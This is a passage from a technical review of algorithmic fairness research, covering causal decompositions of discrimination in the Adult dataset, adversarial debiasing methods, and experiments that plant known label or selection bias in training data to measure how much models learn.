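- Race → Income → Loan. The bank rejects people with low incomes. Zhang, Wu and Wu assume that it can justify this, so they count this part of the difference as explained.

A path-specific effect is the change in the approval rate if race changed along the chosen paths but stayed the same along all the others. For the direct effect, we keep black applicants' postcodes and incomes as they are and ask how many more loans the bank would approve if it believed the applicants were white. If x stands for postcode and income together, the direct effect is

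Σₓ P(loan | white, x) · P(x | black) − P(loan | black)

For the indirect effect, the bank still treats the applicants as black and their incomes stay the same, but their postcodes are distributed like those of white applicants.

Suppose a bank's chance of approving an applicant is 30%, plus 5 percentage points if the applicant is white, 20 for a favoured postcode and 30 for a high income. Suppose also that 80% of white applicants and 30% of black applicants live in favoured postcodes, and that 60% and 40%, respectively, have high incomes. The bank then approves 69% of white applicants and 48% of black applicants. Of the 21-point gap, the direct effect is 5 points, the indirect effect is 20 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 10 points, and income explains 30 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 6 points. The parts add up because each factor contributes a fixed amount. They might not add up if, for example, the bank looked at postcodes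 only when the applicant was black.

Sometimes the data are not enough to estimate the indirect effect. If income also determines where people can afford to live, it affects the loan decision both directly and through postcode. Calculating the indirect effect would then require the same applicant to have one income when choosing a home and another when applying for the loan.

Zhang, Wu and Wu applied this method to the Adult dataset, replacing race with sex, the loan with income, and postcode with marital status. They reduced every attribute to two values and used a standard algorithm to infer the causal arrows from the data. The direct effect of sex on having a high income was 0.025, and the indirect effect through marital status was 0.175. They set the threshold for discrimination at 0.05, which they also attribute to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. By that criterion, the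 records contained no direct discrimination but substantial indirect discrimination against women.

The indirect figure depends heavily on what the researchers chose to count. They treated marital status as an unjustified influence on income. They treated other attributes, such as occupation, as acceptable unless they lay on a path through marital status. Somebody who considered women's exclusion from well-paid occupations discriminatory would get a different number. The indirect effect also includes every path through marital status, even one that continues through working hours, although Zhang, Wu and Wu give working hours as an example of a legitimate explanation. The method also assumes that sex affects marital status, but part of that link could come from who is in the sample. About two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so it is not a cross-section of American adults.

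These effects describe the records, not a model's predictions. Zhang, Wu and Wu write that models are "likely to learn the discriminatory relationship" in historical data, but they don't test this assumption in this paper. They altered the income labels in the training data until both effects were below 0.05, then trained four kinds of classifier on the result. The effects in the predictions were also at or below 0.05, and accuracy fell from about 81.8% to between 80.5% and 81.3%. They reported only accuracy for models trained on the original data, so the experiment does not show how much discrimination those models learned.

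### How the prediction gap depends on the label gap

The companion paper does test the assumption, and it derives a simple identity for the difference between the label gap and the prediction gap. Consider one group. Let p be the share of its members with a positive label, FN the share whom the model rejects despite a positive label, and FP the share whom it accepts despite a negative one. The people the model accepts are those with positive labels, minus those it misses, plus those it accepts wrongly. Their share is therefore

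p − FN + FP

FP − FN is the group's net error. Subtracting the women's total from the men's gives

prediction gap = label gap + (men's net error − women's net error)

FP and FN here are shares of the whole group, whereas the false positive and false negative rates are shares of the people with negative and positive labels, respectively. For example, if 30% of men have a positive label and the model misses a third of those men, FN is 10% and the false negative rate is 33%.

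The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any classifier and any yes-or-no labels, whether or not the labels are correct. A model that reproduces every label also reproduces the label gap exactly, as does an inaccurate model with the same net error in both groups. A model can narrow the gap only if its net error differs between men and women.

Zhang, Wu and Wu fitted a causal model to Adult and used it as an artificial population to test what classifiers do in practice. In this test, they counted every effect of sex on income as discriminatory. Since nothing in their model causes sex, the total effect equals the label gap, which was 0.13 in the artificial population. The gap is about 0.19 in the real records, so the fitted model presumably lost some of the link between sex and income.

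They drew 100 training sets of each size and trained two kinds of classifier. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions about their features, and a support vector machine fits a boundary meant to separate the two classes by a wide margin. The table gives the average gaps from *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (2018), the published version of the companion paper.

| Training examples | Label gap in training data | Prediction gap, decision tree | Prediction gap, support vector machine |
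|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.131 | 0.139 | 0.125 |
| 2,000 | 0.131 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| 10,000 | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.150 |

The prediction gaps are measured over the whole artificial population, not just the people in the training set. On average, both classifiers reproduced the label gap to within about two points, but individual models varied more. For support vector machines trained on 10,000 examples, the reported variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.066, nearly half the average gap.

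The team then removed the label gap before training, using two methods from earlier work. One, called massaging, changes some of the labels. The other leaves the labels alone and changes the features so that they no longer reveal sex. These are the averages for decision trees:

| Training examples | Label gap after changing labels | Resulting prediction gap | Gap in training data after changing features | Resulting prediction gap |
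|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.0002 | 0.092 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.061 | 0.001 | 0.107 |

About half of the original gap remained after massaging, even though men and women now had positive labels at almost the same rate. By the identity, nearly all of the remainder must come from a difference in net errors. This may be because massaging changes only some people's labels, and the tree treats those people as exceptions among otherwise similar people. When the team also randomly changed some of the tree's predictions to balance its errors, the gap fell to about 0.015.

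Balancing the errors did not solve the problem for the second method, and the figures in the last column include that step. The classifier was trained on altered features but was then applied to people whose features were unaltered and still revealed their sex. Equal shares of positive labels in the training data are therefore not enough to ensure equal shares of positive predictions.

### A network that tries to hide a person's sex

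Beutel and colleagues approached the problem through the model's hidden representation of each person, which is the set of numbers a neural network's layers compute between input and output. If someone can work out a person's sex from that representation, the network can use sex in its predictions.

Their network has one hidden layer and two outputs, or "heads", that share it. The main head predicts income, and the second head, the adversary, predicts sex. Training improves both heads at their own tasks in the usual way, but it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before applying it to the hidden layer. This reversed gradient changes the hidden layer in the direction that makes sex harder to predict. The number λ sets the importance of hiding sex relative to predicting income.

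Without the adversary, the network had an accuracy of 82.3% and a prediction gap of 0.1911, or about 19 points, between men and women. That gap should be compared with the label gap, but the paper's figures for the labels almost certainly contain an error. Beutel and colleagues write that 30.6% of men and 16.5% of women had high incomes. The label gap would then be 14.1 points, and the network would have widened it by 5.

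But they also write that 67% of the people were men and that women made up only 15% of high earners. Out of 1,000 people, 670 would be men, and 205 of those men would have high incomes. If they are 85% of high earners, about 36 of the 330 women have high incomes, or 11%. In the test data of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 590 of 5,421 women had high incomes, also 11%. The label gap is therefore about 0.197, and the network slightly narrowed it. Beutel and colleagues set the cut-off so that the network predicted high incomes at the same overall rate as in the training data, which helps explain why the two gaps are so close.

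In their main experiment, Beutel and colleagues varied the examples used to train the adversary. The sex of the people in these examples must be known, but the sample can be small and unrepresentative. If the adversary is trained only on people with high incomes, the network learns to remove information about sex from its representation of high earners. It should then recognise high-earning men and women at the same rate, which is called equal opportunity. Training the adversary only on low earners should likewise lead the network to recognise low-earning men and women at the same rate. Beutel and colleagues expected training on both groups to produce demographic parity.

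The results mostly matched. Training the adversary on high earners did most to equalise the rates at which the network recognised high-earning men and women. Training it on low earners did the same for low-earning men and women, and using both groups improved every measure. A sample with equal numbers of men and women worked better and gave more stable results than one with the dataset's 67% men, but it reduced accuracy more. Even 500 examples, or 1.5% of the training data, usually had a clear effect.

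However, the argument for demographic parity works only if the adversary's sample has the same mix of incomes within each sex as the population. Suppose that half of the men and half of the women in the sample have high incomes. The adversary could not predict sex even from everyone's true income, so it would not push the network to change its predictions. In the full population, those predictions would still have a gap of nearly 20 points between men and women.

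### Removing the part of a step that helps the adversary

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell moved the adversary to the end of the model, where it receives the model's prediction instead of a hidden layer's output. For demographic parity, the adversary is trained to infer sex from the prediction alone. For equalised odds, it also receives the recorded label, so the prediction is useful to the adversary only if it contains information about sex that the label does not.

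They also changed how the model learns. Let g be the gradient of the model's own loss, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and h the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. The model takes a step in the direction opposite to

g − proj_h(g) − αh

where proj_h(g) is the part of g that points along h, and α is a positive number. Subtracting this part removes any improvement in the model that would also help the adversary. The last term makes the adversary's task harder.

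If g = (3, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 1, the part of g along h is (3, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 1), and subtracting h gives (−1, 1). The model therefore moves in the direction (1, −1), which reduces its own loss through the second weight and increases the adversary's loss through the first. With a reversed gradient and λ = 1, it would instead combine g and h into (2, 1) and move in the direction (−2, −1), which helps the adversary. In this example, a reversed gradient hinders the adversary only if λ is greater than 3.

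Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell prove that the model satisfies the chosen fairness measure if training converges and the adversary is strong enough, among other conditions. They acknowledge that neural networks usually do not meet these conditions. They also found training "often touchy". On the Adult dataset, their first models came closer to demographic parity than to the equalised odds they wanted, and they had to increase α gradually during training.

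They first tried the method on an artificial example. Each person belongs to group r = 0 or r = 1 with equal probability and has an unobserved quality v, which is on average one unit higher in group 1. The model receives r and a noisy measurement u of v, and predicts whether a second noisy measurement of v is above zero. Ordinary logistic regression gives a score of about σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ converts any number into a probability. The model uses r because u is noisy, so knowing the group improves the estimate of v. This shows that a model can rely on a sensitive attribute even when all its labels are correct.

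Training against the adversary changed the score to about σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). The negative weight on r cancels the average difference in u between the groups, so the scores have the same distribution in both. But it also reverses which group scores higher among people with the same u. At u = 1, the ordinary model gives members of groups 1 and 0 scores of 0.80 and 0.67, respectively, while the debiased model gives them 0.65 and 0.77.

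Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell also applied the method to word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Before debiasing, the top answers to "he is to she as doctor is to what?" were "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée". Afterwards they were "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". "Nurse" stayed in first place because it was the closest word to "doctor" in those embeddings.

### Checking the identity on real predictions

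Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell used logistic regression on the Adult dataset, with sex among the inputs. They published the full counts of correct and incorrect predictions for the 10,860 men and 5,421 women in the test data, so readers can check the identity on real records. The gaps below come from unrounded figures.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income in the records | 30.0% | 10.9% | 19.1 points |
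| High income predicted, ordinary training | 25.4% | 8.2% | 17.2 points |
| Net error, ordinary training | −4.6% | −2.7% | −1.9 points |
| High income predicted, with adversary | 21.9% | 11.8% | 10.0 points |
| Net error, with adversary | −8.1% | +0.9% | −9.1 points |

The identity holds in both cases: 19.1 − 1.9 = 17.2 and 19.1 − 9.1 = 10.0. The ordinary model reproduced nine tenths of the label gap. It predicted fewer high incomes than the records contained for both men and women, which narrowed the gap in percentage points. But the relative gap grew, because women were 36% as likely as men to have a high income in the records and only 32% as likely to be predicted to have one. The model therefore amplified the bias in its data if we measure bias by the ratio of the two shares, but not if we measure it by their difference.

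Later work gives similar figures. Han and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on ten different splits of Adult and found an average prediction gap of 16.7 points between the sexes, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The gap by race was 12.2 points.

The adversary came close to equalising the error rates. The false positive rate fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men and rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women. The share of high earners the model missed rose from 36.7% to 43.5% for men and fell from 44.9% to 44.6% for women. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

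The debiased model equalised the errors mainly by making more mistakes about low-earning women and high-earning men. It predicted high incomes for 195 more women, but the number of high-earning women it correctly identified rose only from 325 to 327, while the number of low-earning women it wrongly classified as high earners rose from 120 to 313. Among men, it correctly identified 222 fewer high earners.

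A gap of 10 points remained because equalised odds measures errors against the existing labels. If every group has the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the share accepted in a group is f + (t − f)p, where p is its share of positive labels. The gap between two groups' acceptance rates is therefore (t − f) times the gap between their shares of positive labels. Here t is about 0.56 and f about 0.07, so even exactly equal rates would leave a gap of about 9.5 points.

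Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell also compared their error rates with those of Beutel and colleagues, but that comparison is unreliable because the rates they give for Beutel's ordinary model imply a prediction gap of about 6 points, while Beutel and colleagues reported 19.

### Earnings are not judgements

These results confirm that models learn differences between groups from training labels, but the labels in Adult record earnings rather than someone's judgement. If an employer underpays a woman and she earns $40,000, the label "$50,000 or less" is still correct. Survey answers contain mistakes, but none of these studies found that the mistakes differed between men and women.

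Discrimination may well have caused part of the gap, but the Adult dataset does not record what each person would have earned without it. The features are not enough to infer this, because discrimination may already have affected a person's occupation or hours. The analysis by Zhang, Wu and Wu can divide the gap among causal paths, but a person has to decide which paths are unjust.

Whether the prediction is harmful depends on how someone uses it. An economist estimating tax revenue needs a model that reproduces real differences in pay. A bank that used the same model to set credit limits would give women less credit partly because they had been paid less.

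### The $50,000 threshold

Ding and colleagues showed that results on Adult also depend on the arbitrary $50,000 threshold used to label incomes. In 1994, the median American income was $26,000, and an income of $50,000 was higher than 76% of all incomes, 88% of black people's incomes and 89% of women's. Almost all the women and black people in the dataset are therefore labeled as earning less than the threshold. Ordinary logistic regression was 85% accurate overall but 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for black people. The higher accuracy for these groups doesn't show that the model treats them well, since predicting a low income for every woman in Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's test data would be right 89% of the time.

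Ding and colleagues tested how much the threshold matters by reconstructing the dataset from the original survey with exact incomes and moving the threshold between about $6,000 and $70,000. Accuracy, the prediction gap and the gap in true positive rates all changed substantially. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more at a threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000, so papers that used only the standard threshold may have understated this loss.

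They also built replacements for Adult from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The new income dataset has 1.66 million records for 2018 alone. Prediction gaps differed greatly between states, and a model that satisfied demographic parity in one state could violate it in another. By contrast, when they tested a model trained on 2014 national data on each year up to 2018, its accuracy fell slightly but the gap hardly changed.

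The racial gap persisted with more data. In the reconstructed 1994 data, a model correctly identified 58.0% of high-earning white people and 46.5% of high-earning black people, a difference of 11.5 points. In 2018 data with about 32 times as many records, the difference was 14.8 points. Ding and colleagues attribute this to persistent inequality, which a larger sample measures more precisely but does not remove. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of sample size, because the year also changed and an income of $50,000 was more common in 2018.

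The prediction gap by sex also depends on the dataset. Han and colleagues found an average gap of 9.1 points on one of the newer income datasets, just over half their figure for Adult. A gap of 17 or 19 points is therefore specific to one sample and one threshold, not a general measure of how much bias models learn.

### Later evidence on adversarial training

Adversarial training can help to show where a prediction gap comes from, because if hiding sex or race from a model reduces the gap, the model must have been using information about that attribute. In *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018) simplified the method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell and applied it to the COMPAS records of Florida defendants. An ordinary neural network classified black defendants as high-risk 21 percentage points more often than white defendants. Adding an adversary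 trained to predict race from the risk score cut the difference to 2 points, while the AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.70. Both AUCs were calculated on the assumption that the recorded reoffences were correct. Wadsworth and colleagues also tested an adversary that took a hidden layer as input, as in Beutel's design, and found it less stable.

Other researchers had similar difficulties. Han and colleagues found that adversarial debiasing gave scattered results and that changing its strength did not reliably control the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, unlike with most other methods. Beutel, Chen and colleagues, in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, tested the method on a Google system that predicts whether content breaks a product's rules. The original system's false positive rate was 5.3 times as high for one group as for everyone else. Adversarial training reduced such differences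 but was sometimes unstable, so they proposed a simpler penalty on the correlation between predictions and group membership. They assumed the human raters who supplied the labels were unbiased, but noted that this was difficult to check.

A network's representations can also retain information about an attribute that an adversary fails to predict. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the adversary performed poorly throughout training, apparently because the network had hidden the attribute. But a new classifier, trained afterwards on the same representations, recovered a substantial amount of information about it. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) likewise describes removal as often incomplete.

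This matters because researchers still use the method. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) predicts hiring scores with a shared network and a reversed gradient much like Beutel's. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) audits models that predict whether students will answer their next question correctly. It checks that the adversary does no better than chance at the end of training and, though not for every type of model, that the adversary can learn when λ is small. These checks can reveal a faulty adversary, but a new classifier might still succeed where the adversary failed.

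Hiding an attribute can also remove useful evidence. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024), the adversarial method had the lowest accuracy on every dataset among the methods that intervene during training. The study suggests that removing information about the attribute also removes related features the model needs.

Iftimie and Zinn (2025), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, first written in 2020, found that the success of debiasing can depend on the labels. They applied Beutel's reversed gradient to a language model that classified tweets as normal, spam, abusive or hateful, with an adversary that tried to identify African-American English. In the training data, tweets in that dialect were labeled "abusive" more often than other tweets. Adversarial training made the dialect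 harder for the adversary to identify, but had little or no effect on the differences in the classifier's errors.

They then selected the training tweets so that each label was equally common in both dialect groups. On this data, the reversed gradient reduced the sum of three fairness gaps from 0.307 to 0.258, although one of the three grew. The improvement disappeared when they combined the four categories into two. Matching the label shares did not correct individual labels, so any harmless tweets in African-American English that annotators had mistaken for abuse were still mislabeled in the training data.

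## Experiments that plant a known bias in the data

Researchers can measure how much bias a model learns from its training data by planting the bias themselves. They start with data whose labels they treat as correct, add a bias of known size, train a model, and compare its predictions with the original labels. If they change nothing else, the planted bias causes any difference between this model and one trained on the original data. Researchers cannot make this comparison with existing records such as the Adult dataset, because nobody knows what those records would contain without discrimination. Jiang and Nachum used parts of this design when they mislabeled digits, as did Zhang, Wu and Wu when they built an artificial population from Adult.

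A researcher can plant a bias by changing labels or by changing who is in the dataset. *How to be fair?* models both. In its model of label bias, the chance that a label changes depends only on the person's group and correct label. In its model of selection bias, the chance that a person enters the dataset depends on the same two things, so selection multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same constant for everyone in a group.

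These two biases affect well-qualified people differently. Suppose a woman's inputs give her a 90% chance of being qualified, or odds of 9 to 1. If half of the qualified women are missing from the data, her odds fall to 4.5 to 1, a chance of 82%. If they are all present but half have a negative label, her chance of a positive label falls to 45%, and a model with a cut-off of 50% rejects her.

### Digits on coloured backgrounds

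In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) trained about 3,000 models while varying the link between the label and a sensitive attribute. Most of the models used methods for reducing bias. The baselines were two ordinary neural networks: a fully connected network and a convolutional network, which detects local patterns in images.

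The main dataset consisted of 50,000 handwritten digits. Even digits counted as "eligible" and odd ones as "ineligible". The background colour was the sensitive attribute, with blue for the disadvantaged group and red for the advantaged one. Every label was correct, and the bias came only from which digits received which colour. In the test set, half of the digits on each colour were even, so a model that ignored colour and read every digit correctly would have a prediction gap of zero.

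| Even digits in training, blue and red | Label gap in training | Prediction gap, fully connected | Prediction gap, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 10% and 90% | 80 points | 35 points | 21 points |
| 1% and 99% | 98 points | 86 points | 88 points |

With the strongest link, the accuracy of both networks fell from about 95% to 56%, not much better than guessing. These figures are optimistic, because Reddy and colleagues reported the best value of each measure across all the training settings they tried.

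The sharp increase in the last row probably occurred because colour became more useful than shape in training. The networks could read about 95% of digits correctly by shape, so shape was still the better guide when colour matched the label 90% of the time. When colour matched 99% of the time, it was the better guide, and the networks mostly followed it, although the digits were as legible as before.

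A less conspicuous cue reduced accuracy less. Reddy and colleagues placed a small grey square at the top left of 90% of even digits and at the top right of 90% of odd ones. Accuracy fell to 86% for the fully connected network and 90% for the convolutional one, compared with 81% and 88% when colour had the same link to the label. The fairness measures by colour did not change consistently, so an audit by colour would have missed the networks' reliance on the square.

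Reddy and colleagues also used the Adult dataset, with age as the sensitive attribute. They could not control the link between age and income, so they varied it by changing how they divided people into two age groups. When one group was people aged 25 to 43, it contained half of the high earners and half of everyone else, and the fully connected network had a prediction gap of 3 points. When the group was people under 30, it contained 6% of high earners and 36% of everyone else, which works out to a label gap of about 28 points. The prediction gap was 22 points, on a test set where both age groups had the same share of high earners. This supports the result for digits, but it is weaker evidence of cause because the people in each group changed along with the strength of the link.

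### Missing people and wrong labels

Reddy and colleagues also made blue digits rare without linking colour to the label. The harm from this under-representation depended on the type of model. When 1% of both even and odd digits were blue, the prediction gap was 24 points for the fully connected network and 1 point for the convolutional one. At 0.1%, or about 50 blue images, the gaps were 41 and 7 points.

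The team tested whether the problem was the small number of blue images or their small share by keeping the share at 0.1% and enlarging the dataset by a factor of up to 1,000. The convolutional network made little use of the additional blue images, which suggests that their small share was the main problem for that model.

Ceccon and colleagues found that under-representation had smaller effects on real data. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group barely changed the gap in true positive rates. Removing the whole group widened the gap from 8 to 21 points for women in Adult and from 1 to 6 points for women in the chest X-rays. In the other six combinations of dataset and attribute, the gap grew by no more than 2 points or shrank. One likely reason the effects were smaller than with the digits is that education and working hours predict income in similar ways for men and women, while a new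 background colour changes most of an image.

Wrong labels did more damage, even in modest numbers. Changing 20% of women's positive labels to negative widened the gap from 8 to 21 points in the Adult dataset, as much as removing every woman from the training data did. In the X-ray data, the same change widened it from 1 to 9 points.

Ceccon and colleagues then combined the two problems by changing 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels and comparing training on the whole dataset with training on the advantaged group alone. Leaving the disadvantaged group out narrowed the gap in six of the eight combinations. A model trained without the mislabeled group applies the pattern it learned from the other group, whose labels were not altered. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that adding more members of a disadvantaged group without checking their labels can do more harm than good. The evidence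 for this is limited, however, because only one of the six reductions was larger than its standard deviation across repeated runs. That reduction, for marital status in Adult, was 13 points, about twice its standard deviation.

### The trade-off between fairness and accuracy

Wick and colleagues found that making a classifier fairer also made it more accurate when they measured accuracy against unbiased labels (see the first section), whereas many other studies have found that it reduces accuracy. They used synthetic data and the COMPAS records. For COMPAS, they treated the recorded reoffences as correct and derived a biased set of labels from them. In one version of the test data, they also removed cases until both racial groups had the same share of positive labels.

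The experiments measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The fairer classifiers' advantage, when they were scored against the unbiased labels, grew with the amount of planted label bias.

By contrast, on the version of COMPAS in which the groups' shares of positive labels still differed, enforcing equal acceptance rates reduced accuracy even against the unbiased labels when the label bias was small. It increased accuracy once the bias was large enough.

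A simple calculation shows why the crossover occurs. Suppose 50% of men and 45% of women are qualified, and a labeller rejects a share f of the qualified women. A model that copies the labels wrongly rejects 45% × f of all women. A model that accepts 50% of women, to match the men, wrongly accepts at least 5% of all women. If it accepts every qualified woman, it makes fewer mistakes than the first model once f exceeds one ninth. The model must choose the right women because, as *How to be fair?* points out, restoring the right totals is not enough if the wrong people's labels change.

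Wick and colleagues next added selection bias. They held label bias at 20% and made positive examples less likely to belong to the protected group in the training data, but not in the test data. The ordinary classifier learned this association between group and label and was unfair to the protected group. Two methods that enforced fairness using the training data were unfair to everyone else. They had learned to equalise the groups in a sample where qualified members of the protected group were unusually rare, so they overcompensated on the test data, where those people were present in normal numbers. A method that equalised acceptance rates on a separate, unlabeled sample without selection bias kept the rates nearly equal at every level of selection bias.

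### A planted advantage for men in university admissions

The theory section showed that label bias reaches a model's scores only to the extent that the inputs reveal each person's group. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested this on 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Each application included a CV, transcripts, essays and three letters of recommendation, and admissions officers had scored it from 4 to 20. Isley and colleagues treated these scores as correct, then raised each man's score and lowered each woman's by a random amount with mean b and a standard deviation of 1, where b ranged from 0 to 2.5 points.

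Let π be the probability that an applicant is a man, given everything the model can tell from the application. The best prediction of the planted bonus is then bπ − b(1 − π), or b(2π − 1). Suppose someone rewrites a woman's application so that it appears to come from a man, without changing her qualifications. If this raises π by D on average, the predicted score rises by 2bD. The total effect of the rewriting is

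bias = baseline + 2b × D

where the baseline is the effect it would have on a model trained on the true scores. D is zero if the inputs contain no trace of gender and 1 if they reveal it completely. The same reasoning gives the difference of 0.2(2q − 1) between the two scores in the earlier hobby example, where D is 2q − 1 and the labeller's bias is 0.2.

The formula assumes that the planted bonus depends only on the applicant's gender. It applies to any model that correctly predicts the average biased score.

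To apply it, Isley and colleagues converted the applications into text embeddings, with about 1,000 numbers per applicant. They left out the recorded gender, but a model could still infer it from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.996. They then used language models to produce a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles and other signs of gender. They estimated D at 0.91, so nearly all of the planted bias should carry over.

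The baseline was −0.64 ± 0.56 points, so a model trained on the true scores slightly favoured the female versions. The formula predicts a bias towards men of about 1.2 points for a planted advantage of b = 1 and about 3.9 points for b = 2.5, and the measured bias broadly matched it. When the team simulated admitting the top 20% of applicants by predicted score, the share of women fell to almost zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of those admitted also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

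Removing explicit signs of gender, such as names and pronouns, before computing the embeddings reduced the AUC only to 0.813. The rest of the text therefore still contained enough information for a model to learn part of the bias.

Isley and colleagues then replaced the embeddings with a rubric of 396 measures that admissions officers considered relevant, such as grades in particular subjects, years of work in different sectors and the strength of recommendations. Language models scored each application on these measures. The AUC for guessing gender fell to 0.617, and models trained on the rubric showed almost no bias between male and female versions of an application at any level of b. The classes these models selected were also the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores.

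The text embeddings predicted the biased scores better than the rubric did, but the rubric predicted the true scores better. Anyone choosing between them by accuracy against the biased labels would therefore have chosen wrongly. The same reversal occurs in the worked example in the first section.

The rubric had an advantage on accuracy. The team based it on the officers' own scoring guide, revised it where preliminary predictions differed greatly from the officers' judgement, and then measured accuracy against those officers' scores. When the team instead judged the admitted classes by previous grades and entrance-test results, the rubric performed well but was not always best.

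A rubric also cannot block a bias that works through a legitimate qualification. Isley and colleagues planted an advantage for graduates in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men. Because the rubric included degree subject, the quality of the admitted class fell as the advantage grew, even though the rubric models still treated male and female versions of the same applicant alike.

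The study also found that treating the male and female versions of an application alike does not guarantee a fair result. Averaging the predictions for the two versions gives both the same score, but substantially fewer women gained admission this way than under the rubric. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some qualifications more common among women, and that gender partly stood in for them. Cancelling the effect of gender then penalised qualified women. Consistent with this, the original scores of men and women with similar rubric measures did not differ significantly.

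### Outlines drawn too tightly for women

Labels can also be biased in degree. In image segmentation, the label is a mask that marks which pixels belong to an object, and annotators may draw it more tightly for some groups than for others. Parikh and colleagues imitated this with 30,000 photographs of faces. They left the men's masks unchanged and shrank the masks for a share of the women, which they varied from 0% to 100%. They scored each prediction by its intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and reference masks overlap divided by the total area they cover.

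| Women's masks shrunk | IoU gap, scored on the original masks | IoU gap, scored on the altered masks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 points | 11.4 points |
| 75% | 17.0 points | 10.0 points |

Between these two levels, the true gap tripled, but the gap a developer would have seen narrowed slightly. Shrinking every woman's mask widened the true gap to 21.0 points.

The planted bias also changed how the network represented faces. As the share of shrunken masks rose from 0% to 100%, the distance between the average internal representations of men and women grew from 7.5 to 19.0. Some separation existed at 0%, perhaps because of real visual differences, but distinguishing the sexes became more useful for the task once sex helped to predict how tight the mask would be.

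One of the team's corrections supports this explanation. They gave the network each person's group during training, then labeled everyone a man when it made predictions. With half of the women's masks shrunk, this reduced the gap from 5.5 points to 0.5. The network could evidently outline women's faces accurately but had learned a different style of outline for them. With all of the women's masks shrunk, the correction left a gap of about 9 points. An attempt to hide sex from the network with an adversary widened the gap to 6.7 points when half of the masks were shrunk.

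Parikh and colleagues knew which labels were wrong, so they could also check their method of detecting label bias, which looks for labels that differ from a model's confident predictions. The suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1% with no planted bias to 9.3% at 25% and 15.0% at 50%, while the rate for men stayed near 3%. At 100%, the signal weakened because the network had learned the shrunken outlines.

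Natural differences between annotators were harder to detect. The team used skin photographs that had each been outlined by several people, and assigned looser outlines to darker skin. But the suspected error rate was already 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before this change, and that difference obscured the effect of the planted bias.

### How the gap grows with the planted bias

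Larger planted biases mostly produced larger gaps, but the gaps grew in different ways.

| Data | Planted bias | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, text embeddings | b = 0, 1, 2.5 | −0.6, 1.2, 3.9 points of predicted score, by the formula |
| Coloured digits, convolutional network | label gap of 0, 80, 98 points | prediction gap of 1, 21, 88 points |
| Faces | 50%, 75%, 100% of women's masks shrunk | IoU gap of 5.5, 17.0, 21.0 points |
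| Adult, sex | 0%, 20%, 80%, 100% of women's positive labels changed | true positive rate gap of 8, 21, 52, 55 points |
| Chest X-rays, sex | same changes | 1, 9, 40, 48 points |
| Folktables, ethnicity | same changes for the minority | 5, 5, 8, 9 points |

The admissions bias grows linearly because the model predicts a score, using a type of regression whose predictions change in proportion to changes in the labels. Most of the other models make yes-or-no decisions, so a change in the average label matters only when it moves a case across the cut-off. In the face experiment, pixels near the edge of a face are mostly labeled "face" until about half of the masks are shrunk, and mostly "background" after that, which fits the jump between 50% and 75%.

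In Adult, the gap widens from the start because the inputs predict the label much less reliably. Many high-earning women have only a slightly better than even chance of a positive label, so changing a fifth of the labels pushes them below the cut-off. Once 80% of the labels are changed, the model identifies few high-earning women, and further changes make little difference. In Folktables, where the proxies for ethnicity are weak, the gap hardly changes.

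The smaller doses of bias are probably more informative about real labels than the extreme ones, since few human labellers would reject every qualified member of a group. The same amount of label bias can have a large effect on one dataset and almost none on another. Changing 20% of the positive labels widened the gap by 13 points for sex in Adult, 8 in the chest X-rays, 7 in the skin photographs, 4 in COMPAS and less than 1 in Folktables.

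### Simple errors, doubtful originals and real judgements

Planted biases are simpler than real ones. Most of these experiments gave all members of a group who shared a true label the same chance of being mislabeled, or shifted all scores in a group by the same average amount. *How to be fair?* calls this assumption a "banality of evil" principle and acknowledges that it is a simplification. A real evaluator might undervalue only certain achievements or be unfair only in borderline cases. A model could learn such a pattern more or less easily than random errors, depending on whether its inputs reveal the pattern.

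The original labels may already be biased. Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets unbiased only in the sense that they are random samples of the original data, and their COMPAS models had a gap of 17 points before they changed any labels. Experiments on such data measure only the effect of the added bias. Legast, Fouss and Calders reduce this problem by starting with real datasets that have little discrimination, then adding label and selection bias. They found that how well fairness methods worked depended on the type of bias and on other characteristics of the dataset.

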